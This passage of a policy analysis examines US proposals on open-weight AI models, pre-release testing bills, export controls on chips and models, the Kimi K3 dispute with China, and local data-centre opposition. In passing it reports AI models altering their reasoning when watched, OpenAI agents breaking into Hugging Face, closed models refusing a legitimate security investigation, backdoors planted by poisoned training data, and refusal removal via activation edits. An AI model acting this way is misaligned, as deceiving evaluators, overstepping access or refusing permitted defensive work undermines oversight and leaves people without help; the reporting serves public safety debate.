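For open weights, the most important difference between the proposals is what happens before officials reach a decision. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays unreleased. The developer may release it under the FRONTIER Act's July text unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes, and under Anthropic's draft unless the Commerce Department persuades a judge to stop it. A late decision can still do some good if the model is closed, but almost none if the developer has already published the weights.

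The July text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model and later released the weights would therefore have to write a second report. But it may publish that report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials might first read the test results on the day people start downloading the model.

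The July bill might give officials some earlier warning. Developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would have to report to the Commerce Department every three months on risks from models they use internally. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed private assessor, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the assessor would mainly examine the company's safety practices and might report only twice a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

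If the Secretary did act in time, the July bill would give the Secretary strong powers. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could get a hearing, after which the Secretary could issue a renewable 90-day order. Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

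An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from slightly changing a blocked model and publishing it under another name. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights before the order would probably be free to keep using them.

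The Kill Switch Act fits open weights least well. A company that gives a model away may earn much less than $500 million from it and so be exempt, however dangerous the model is. If it earned enough to be covered, it would have to remain able to shut down a system running on other people's computers, which it cannot do. The bill also may not cover the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

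The Beyer draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might affect open-weight developers as much as testing would. A company can correct a fault in a closed model after the first complaint, but if it has published the weights, it might face claims over the same fault for years. Courts would also have to decide whether a model still counts as the developer's own after someone else has retrained it.

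### What counts as too dangerous

The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's or user's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds but limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls.

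Such a definition leaves most harms from open models to other laws. It would not cover a model that produces sexual images of children. It also would not cover a model that made fraud somewhat easier for thousands of separate criminals, even if they took more than $1 billion in total, because no single incident would be large enough.

The July text also exempts information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. NTIA's idea of marginal risk, by contrast, includes existing models in the comparison. Under the bill, a developer could not defend a new open model by showing that an older one gives the same dangerous advice. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it could also lead officials to block a model when doing so would hardly reduce the danger.

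Another provision would require private assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, especially if it poses a low chance of a very large disaster.

### Whether the tests and testers are good enough

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations, audits and comparable reports in a similar plan from OpenAI all depend on methods that do not yet exist. Congress can order officials to develop these methods, but cannot be sure they will work by a given date.

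Testing whether a model can help make a weapon is difficult but fairly direct, since experts can give it tasks and check the answers. It is harder to test whether a model would deceive its developers, because it may recognise the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra changed its written explanations when it recognised that it was being watched, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a model might behave well only until the test is over. Testing before release therefore protects better against misuse than against loss of control.

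Who does the testing also matters. The FRONTIER Act's July text would license private assessors, check their methods and require them to be independent of the AI industry. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Government evaluators would avoid this problem, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire enough people who understand frontier models.

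Hashim also criticises how Anthropic's draft would block a model. A court would have to decide the case without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. The draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. This is a serious fault for open weights, because publishing them before the judge ruled could make the case pointless.

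An official who can block a model without a judge can also do so for bad reasons. The events of June, when Anthropic lost access to its own products for almost three weeks, illustrate this objection. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act's July text would allow a temporary order, followed by a hearing and court review. It would also make this process the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

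Anthropic told reporters that its draft contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and the company would revise it. Amodei went further in his November essay. He proposed independent tests, backed by government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

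Even good tests could arrive late. Most of the Beyer draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency orders would be available almost at once. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If that gap held, open models would need just over four months to match the best closed models available when the draft became law. Routine testing would still be more than a year away. American tests would also do little about foreign developers that published weights from countries where American officials could not enforce an order.

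### Whether testing rules protect the largest companies

Max von Thun, who runs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, suspects that commercial interests influence the campaign for safety rules, though he told Tom's Hardware that many people sincerely hold these views on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums on models that cheaper open-weight rivals can nearly match, so a rule that delayed those rivals would benefit both companies, whatever their motives for supporting it.

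The charge of regulatory capture is that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large companies can influence how officials define a dangerous ability, lend them experts and supply most of the data for their tests. They can also spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in sales.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it would require little of small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill ties its duties to heavy spending on AI so that smaller developers can keep building. Under the July text, a start-up that trained a model with less than 10²⁶ operations would have no duties, and only a few of the richest companies would need a licensed assessor. Trump made almost the opposite complaint in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

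The sponsors' reply is convincing for start-ups but less so for large companies that publish weights. If a model fails a test, a closed developer can add a filter and try again, but an open developer cannot rely on filters and may have to retrain the model or keep it private. Supporters of testing can fairly say that this reflects a real difference in risk, provided the test measures danger accurately. If the test is vague, cautious officials may refuse open models because a mistake would be permanent. A neutral rule could then become close to the ban that Anthropic says it never sought.

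The thresholds that protect small developers also leave a safety gap, because the July bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms will make such models more common, yet the bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress could lower it, but that would burden some of the small developers the sponsors meant to spare.

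## The case for keeping model weights open

Opponents of restrictions think developers should be free to publish weights and the law should punish people who misuse them. Their case drew wide attention in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. The company planned to publish the model's weights. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models. A White House official called the reports "baseless speculation", but within days two groups of companies wrote letters opposing restrictions.

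### The July 2026 letters

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of small technology companies, wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department. Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, signed the letter, as did 178 other founders and companies, according to a commentary from the Atlantic Council. They warned that cutting Americans off from foreign open models would "function as a tax on intelligence" and entrench the companies that already lead the market.

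The signatories cited a survey of founders connected to Y Combinator. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. The Atlantic Council says only that nearly half use such models to power their products. Neither gives the number of respondents, and young companies in one investor's network probably use open models more than American businesses in general do.

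The start-ups would still let the government stop an American developer from publishing weights if officials showed that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. The MONITOR Act instead puts the burden of proof on developers, who cannot release a model until a regulator approves it.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and 21 other organisations published the second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning them, and asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, not including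 Anthropic.

Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever trained it, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) names the signatories Baseten and Fireworks, which host models for other companies, as businesses that already benefit from cheap Chinese models. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic together received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, and Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) describes open models as a threat to their dominance. Because companies on both sides have so much money at stake, the number of signatures is poor evidence of who is right.

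### Competition and lower prices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough servers can sell access to it. The hosts all offer the same product, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Weber and Renbarger put Kimi K3's price at about a third of what leading American models cost. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and leave the rest paying Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

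A law that covered only the most dangerous models would leave much of this competition in place, because many customers do not need the best model. "We need something good enough," one technology executive told the Associated Press, according to The Week's *AI*. The signatories of the 24 July letter themselves recommend saving the strongest models for the hardest problems and using cheaper ones elsewhere. But a company selling a coding tool, or another product that depends on near-frontier ability, would have to buy that ability from a few closed developers.

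Cheap open models might also make it harder to fund new ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software, and that a lab that earns little from selling access may be unable to fund its next training run. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency lobbying group Coin Center, replies that companies spent heavily on the internet's cables and data centres while its core protocols stayed open, and made their money from services. If Ball is right, people who want frontier training to slow down may see lower profits at the frontier as a reason to favour open weights.

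### Protection against concentrated power

The owner of a closed model can raise its price, change its rules or withdraw it. A government can also force the owner to do so, as American officials did with Anthropic's models in June. Nobody can do any of this to a copy on a user's own computer. Coin Center accepts that open models will help criminals but considers concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates".

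Some people who fear an AI catastrophe find this persuasive. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligence, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He is neutral about open weights and says most AI safety organisations have been too.

Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to build the next one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power, data, source code and weights as separate parts of AI openness, and a developer who publishes weights may share none of the others. Users of open models therefore still depend on a few rich companies, which can stop publishing at any time. Users can keep the models already published, which gives them some bargaining power, but those models lose value as better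 closed ones appear.

Supporters of limits also object that open weights give more people the power to do harm. Coin Center's comparison is reasonable for fraud and theft, which societies survive, but it is much less reassuring if a single user could start a pandemic.

### Independent safety research

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open models, gives several examples of what researchers have learned by examining and altering weights directly. One team found that suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity could stop it from refusing requests. Another found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Without these findings, developers might have trusted these safeguards far more than they should have.

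Such research does not always require publishing the weights. A company can let vetted researchers inspect them under supervision, or let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a fine-tuning service, says this approach keeps most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor users and revoke access. But the company would choose who investigated its product, and might not choose its harshest critics.

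Limits on foreign models could also leave American researchers knowing less about them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would stop Americans from examining these models while everyone else still could. A law could meet this objection by exempting research.

### Privacy and local control

The Little Tech Association says organisations such as rural hospitals, factories and defence suppliers need to keep their data on their own machines. They can do this with an open model, which they can also adapt to their work and keep using if a supplier changes its prices.

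This argument is weaker for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Just loading the model would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips, so a rural hospital would probably have to rent them from another company. Smaller models are better suited to local use, and most proposed limits would not apply to them.

Running a model locally also does not reveal how its developer trained it. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a hidden "backdoor" in a language model. A hospital that runs a model locally to keep its records private could still have one that malfunctions when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

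### Defence against attacks

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's security team tried to use leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling malicious code from a criminal. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers, so the stolen credentials were not sent outside the company. Coin Center uses the term "friendly fire" for safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers.

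This is a good argument for giving defenders useful models, but publishing weights is only one way to do that. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so that they could prepare before the public got it. However, vetting takes time, and a small company under attack may not have been approved for access.

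The signatories of the 24 July letter go further and argue that wide access helps defenders find and fix flaws. Wide access also helps attackers find those flaws, and many organisations are slow to install patches. Anthropic doubts that it would help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where someone might make a virus much faster than others could develop and distribute a vaccine.

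### Whether a ban could work

People can copy a published model across borders for almost nothing. The Little Tech Association therefore argues that a ban on downloading Chinese models would not stop them from spreading, and that law-abiding American companies would give them up while criminals and foreign competitors kept using them. Anthropic agrees that barring American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop bad actors. The Next Web points out that Anthropic made a related argument about its own models in June, when it objected to the government's export controls partly because rival models already had the ability that worried officials.

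The objection that limits would be futile is strong against a ban on downloads but weaker against limits on first publication, because an American law could keep an American model private unless someone leaked or stole it. The law would achieve less if a Chinese developer published an equally capable model a few months later. Even then, the delay might give companies time to fix software that the model could be used to attack.

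### Regulating conduct instead of code

Many opponents of restriction would regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Hacking a hospital is a crime whether the hacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. In *A New Era of Prosperity*, the American Innovators Network, one of the original signatories of the 24 July letter, asks officials to enforce existing laws against malicious uses of AI instead of regulating "how AI is built". The Atlantic Council commentary, written by a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, recommends prosecuting Chinese developers who use fraudulent accounts or steal trade secrets, but letting Americans run the published weights.

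Punishment works best when the police can find the offender and the victims can recover. It cannot undo mass deaths, and there may be nobody to punish if an AI acts on its own. Governments already require advance approval for some dangerous products. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, which their makers must show to be safe before using or selling them. Scher works at MIRI, and both authors share its worry that acting only after a disaster could be too late.

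Alexander would wait for the first serious incident, at least where the danger is criminals using open models. He expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should come first and frighten governments into acting. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so the small attack might never come. A ban passed after an attack could block future releases, but it could not recall the model the attacker had used or any stronger one published while the government was waiting.

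### The comparison with encryption

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted messages while keeping a key for the government. Coin Center says criminals and hostile states were never going to use the weaker product, and that strong encryption already existed and would have kept spreading. The comparison with model weights holds well for models that are already public, because files are easy to send across borders and a rule against sharing them would mostly restrict people who obey rules.

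The comparison with encryption holds less well for unpublished models. Daniel Bernstein wrote the encryption program Snuffle as a doctoral student, whereas a frontier model requires thousands of chips, so a government has far fewer developers to watch. Encryption also mainly protects its user's information. It can hide a criminal's plans but does not help write them, while a capable model might.

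Bernstein's lawsuit is the source of the slogan "code is speech". He sued because the State Department would not let him publish Snuffle or his paper about it. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was constitutionally protected speech because cryptographers use such code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force, though other courts have adopted its reasoning.

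That reasoning may not cover weights. Programmers can read source code, but even experts can't understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that weights mainly instruct machines and so generally fall outside First Amendment protection, although he supports open models. Mark and Scher agree, and think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releases even if weights were speech. They expect a law that made AI research secret to face much more difficulty. No court has settled the question of weights, and Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a restriction that prevented people from using a model at all.

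### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, favors encouraging American companies to publish more open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute attributes China's lead partly to American companies' irregular releases, which developers cannot plan around.

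The leading labs want something from Congress in return. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers work with their counterparts elsewhere even on security. The labs have asked for a "safe harbour", a promise that they will not face antitrust liability for such cooperation. Under the institute's proposal:

1. A lab that claims the safe harbour may cooperate with others on safety and against theft and distillation of their models.
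2. In exchange, it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Each version must first pass an independent risk evaluation.

The institute concedes that few models would qualify. A release would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the lab's intellectual property. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because a model better than anything already public is more likely to add new risks. A lab that had promised a release by a certain date would also have a reason to press evaluators to approve it. But the trade would give closed developers, which now have little reason to publish anything, a reason to produce open models that can pass a serious test.

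### Why some supporters call testing a ban

Supporters of open weights often distrust even a neutral test. Anthropic favours open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that prediction is right and the standard stays the same, every leading open model will soon fail, while closed models with the same abilities could still pass because of their filters.

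The government's conduct has added to the suspicion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which supports regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House's voluntary framework excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but a later law might cover them.

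Whether a test amounts to a ban depends partly on what happens to a model that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposal for mandatory federal evaluation in which the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Such a test would not be a ban, but it might fail to stop the release of a dangerous model.

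The case for open weights also depends on how a model compares with those already available. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its open model Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested whether they could help with weapons and hacking. These versions added nothing significant to what existing open models could do, so the company published Inkling's weights. Inkling would pass a test of marginal risk, but it is not among the most capable models, and a frontier model might fail.

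Developers may be able to make a model safe enough to publish by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data. Hacking ability looks harder to remove, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. If nobody can separate the two skills, a strict test for hacking ability would keep the best programming models closed, and supporters of open weights would be right to call the test a ban on open versions of them.

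## The case for denying chips and models to rival states

Many American politicians who oppose a pause at home want strict limits aimed at China. They want to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies, stop the weights of the strongest American models from reaching China, and keep Chinese open-weight models out of government agencies and other sensitive American systems.

Part of the case for denying chips and models to rival states is the fear that someone might use a downloaded model to carry out a catastrophic attack. That danger would be the same whether the model came from China or California. But Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, also describe a worry that if hospitals, banks and armies around the world build on Chinese models, Beijing could shape technical standards, safety rules and even the political assumptions in their software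 for decades. A safe Chinese model could increase that influence, because more people would use it.

Concerns about misuse and about Chinese influence can lead to different policies on American open weights. Someone worried about misuse would keep a dangerous model private whoever built it, while someone worried about Chinese influence may want American companies to publish more. The White House wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that open models have "geostrategic value", and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argues that the United States has to lead in open source. But people in China can also download a published American model, so the government cannot use a model to win foreign users while denying it to China.

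Chip controls appeal both to people who fear a Chinese superintelligence and to people who fear a military rival, since they might slow either. Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, has tried to exploit this overlap. When Congress considered making chipmakers offer critical chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, the company's lobbyists blamed "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. This shocked the Republicans who supported the rule.

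### Kimi K3 and Washington's response

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The model scored 57 on an index of about a dozen tests, three points below the best closed American model. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it was short of computing power.

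On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are too advanced for American companies to sell to China, and had used similar machines in Thailand.

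The public evidence of distillation is suggestive but incomplete. In February, Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, but a model might learn to do this from Claude's writing on the public web. Fable is also unlikely to be the main source, because the June export order kept it offline for more than half of the five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot credited its own changes to the model's architecture, and researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, saw no good evidence for the accusation.

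Senior officials then debated sanctions, a trade blacklist known as the Entity List, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The blacklist could have severely restricted Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. Officials also considered cybersecurity warnings and limits on what federal agencies could buy. The Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but colleagues worried about innovation blocked them, according to Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the state-run *Global Times* that draws on Axios.

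On 27 July China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened "all necessary measures" if American action substantially harmed Chinese interests. American technology companies also objected in open letters and private calls. The administration shelved the toughest options and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August officials told leading AI companies that the new voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. People in the industry expected no harsher measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

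The dispute resumed on 8 September, when the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale with Beijing's knowledge. China again warned that it would retaliate, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). Yet by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Anthropic instead relied on technical defences, such as stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning.

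In November, Trump administration officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it runs its few Chinese models through American providers, which keep its data separate. This addresses the fear that China will read customers' messages well, but it does not rule out a hidden backdoor or reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers.

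### Controls on chips

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, must first enter the United States for a security review, and the government collects a 25% tariff on arrival, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*.

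Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and push them to improve. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, since Huang values the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. His argument also requires China to accept that dependence, and Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 purchases. The Korea Times reported these details in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

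Opponents of the sales cite Chinese developers' own complaints. In a letter about the H200 decision, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators noted that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem. The senators also warned that China wanted the H200 for military and cyber operations.

A ban might slow Chinese AI for a few years but strengthen Chinese chipmakers after that, so both sides could be right. People who expect superintelligence within those few years will care much more about the slowdown. Controls on chipmaking machines could limit how much Chinese chipmakers gain, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called these controls crucial to keeping the American lead.

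Evasion is a serious weakness of chip controls, because Chinese companies can buy smuggled chips or rent computing power in other countries. If Kratsios's allegations about the GB300 servers are true, Moonshot got round the controls. But its shortage of computing power after K3's launch suggests that chips still limited how many people it could serve.

### Controls on models

Export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, Khawam argues, but only at the right chokepoints.

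The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and limited chip sales to most countries. It exempted open weights, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. An American company could therefore have published weights that it could not have sent privately to a customer in China. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

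Senator Hawley introduced a much broader bill that January. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research between the two countries. Downloading a Chinese model could have counted as an import, and wilful violators could have faced prison.

More recent proposals are narrower. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026 with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The purchasing rule might have the larger effect, because government suppliers might have to remove Chinese models from their products. Another House bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress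 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sales of advanced chips to China | Indirect: fewer chips to train and run new models | In force, with licences for some chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exports of chips and closed weights | Exempt | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | AI trade and joint research with China | Could make downloading Chinese weights a crime | Not passed |
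| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use and purchases | Keeps Chinese open models out of federal agencies | In committee |
| House bill on open models | Nothing | Promotes American models | Not yet law |

The FIREWALL Act would restrict models based on their country of origin rather than their capabilities. It would keep a small, harmless Chinese translation model off a government laptop but would not affect an American model that could help someone make a weapon. This approach makes sense if the concern is backdoors or dependence on a rival, but it would do little to prevent a private user from causing a catastrophe.

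### The Nvidia scandal

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. It denies transferring chips illegally.

The scandal helped supporters of chip controls in Congress, who pushed to add several bills they were already promoting to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. The latest version of one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

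Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, disagreed with other China hawks. He said Huang's return was "good for America" and that the allegations seemed to be falling apart, according to Truthout's *Hawks Weaponize Nvidia CEO Scandal to Push Harder Line on China* (2026).

The scandal's effect on public opinion is harder to judge because chip controls were already popular. In an online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 66% supported the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13% opposed it. The MATCH Act, which would make companies in allied countries follow American rules on chipmaking equipment, had 63% support and 14% opposition. In its question on the MATCH Act, AIPI said the rules were meant to prevent sales to China but mentioned no costs, which probably increased support.

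In an Economist/YouGov poll of 13–16 November, 54% of Americans said the alleged affair had compromised national security and 17% said it had not (YouGov, 2026). But people can be alarmed by the allegation without wanting new export rules.

On 23 November, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, released a poll that it said showed voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China and broadly supported investigations of the company, Huang and Trump (Common Dreams, *New Poll*, 2026). But the group had opposed such sales since at least the previous year, and a single poll taken after the scandal cannot show that anyone changed their mind. A pause might also have little practical effect at first, since Nvidia said it had already halted H200 shipments to China.

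### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

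Under the exemption, copies of existing Chinese open models could keep circulating, but the release of new ones is less certain. If developers need even a simplified licence to publish weights, Beijing could refuse one for a model it considers too valuable or too dangerous. American companies that rely on a steady supply of Chinese models might then lose it, whatever Washington does.

### Why rivalry weakens support for limits at home

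Fear of China can lead someone to support chip controls and oppose a pause, because both positions protect the American lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. Chip controls that slowed China by four months would extend the lead to twelve months, while a six-month pause at home would cut it to two.

Someone who fears any superintelligence cares more about when the first one arrives. Chip controls alone would not change that date, because American developers would still get there first, on the same schedule. The pause would delay it by six months. Combining the two measures would keep that delay, and the Americans would still be six months ahead. Amodei's proposal to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls follows much the same logic.

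Chip controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. China's commerce ministry already accuses the United States of trying to monopolise computing power, and Chinese leaders may be less willing to accept shared limits if they think the real aim is to hold China back. On the other hand, if China is short of chips, it has less to lose by agreeing to limit large training runs.

In American politics, people cite China more often to oppose limits at home than to support combining them with restrictions on rival states. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that Trump resists slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, although his administration approved the H200 sales. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could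 destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind.

Gottheimer wants limits on both countries' models. On 10 November he introduced a separate bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that to 60. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Because the bill caps the delay to domestic releases, it may be easier to defend to colleagues worried about China than a pause with no fixed end.

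## Local opposition to data centres as a limit on computing power

The US government uses chip controls to restrict computing power in China. Within the United States, most new restrictions come from towns and counties whose residents do not want a data centre nearby. Most opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise or farmland rather than an AI catastrophe. But AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, so blocking one may still restrict computing power.

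### From zoning meetings to the ballot

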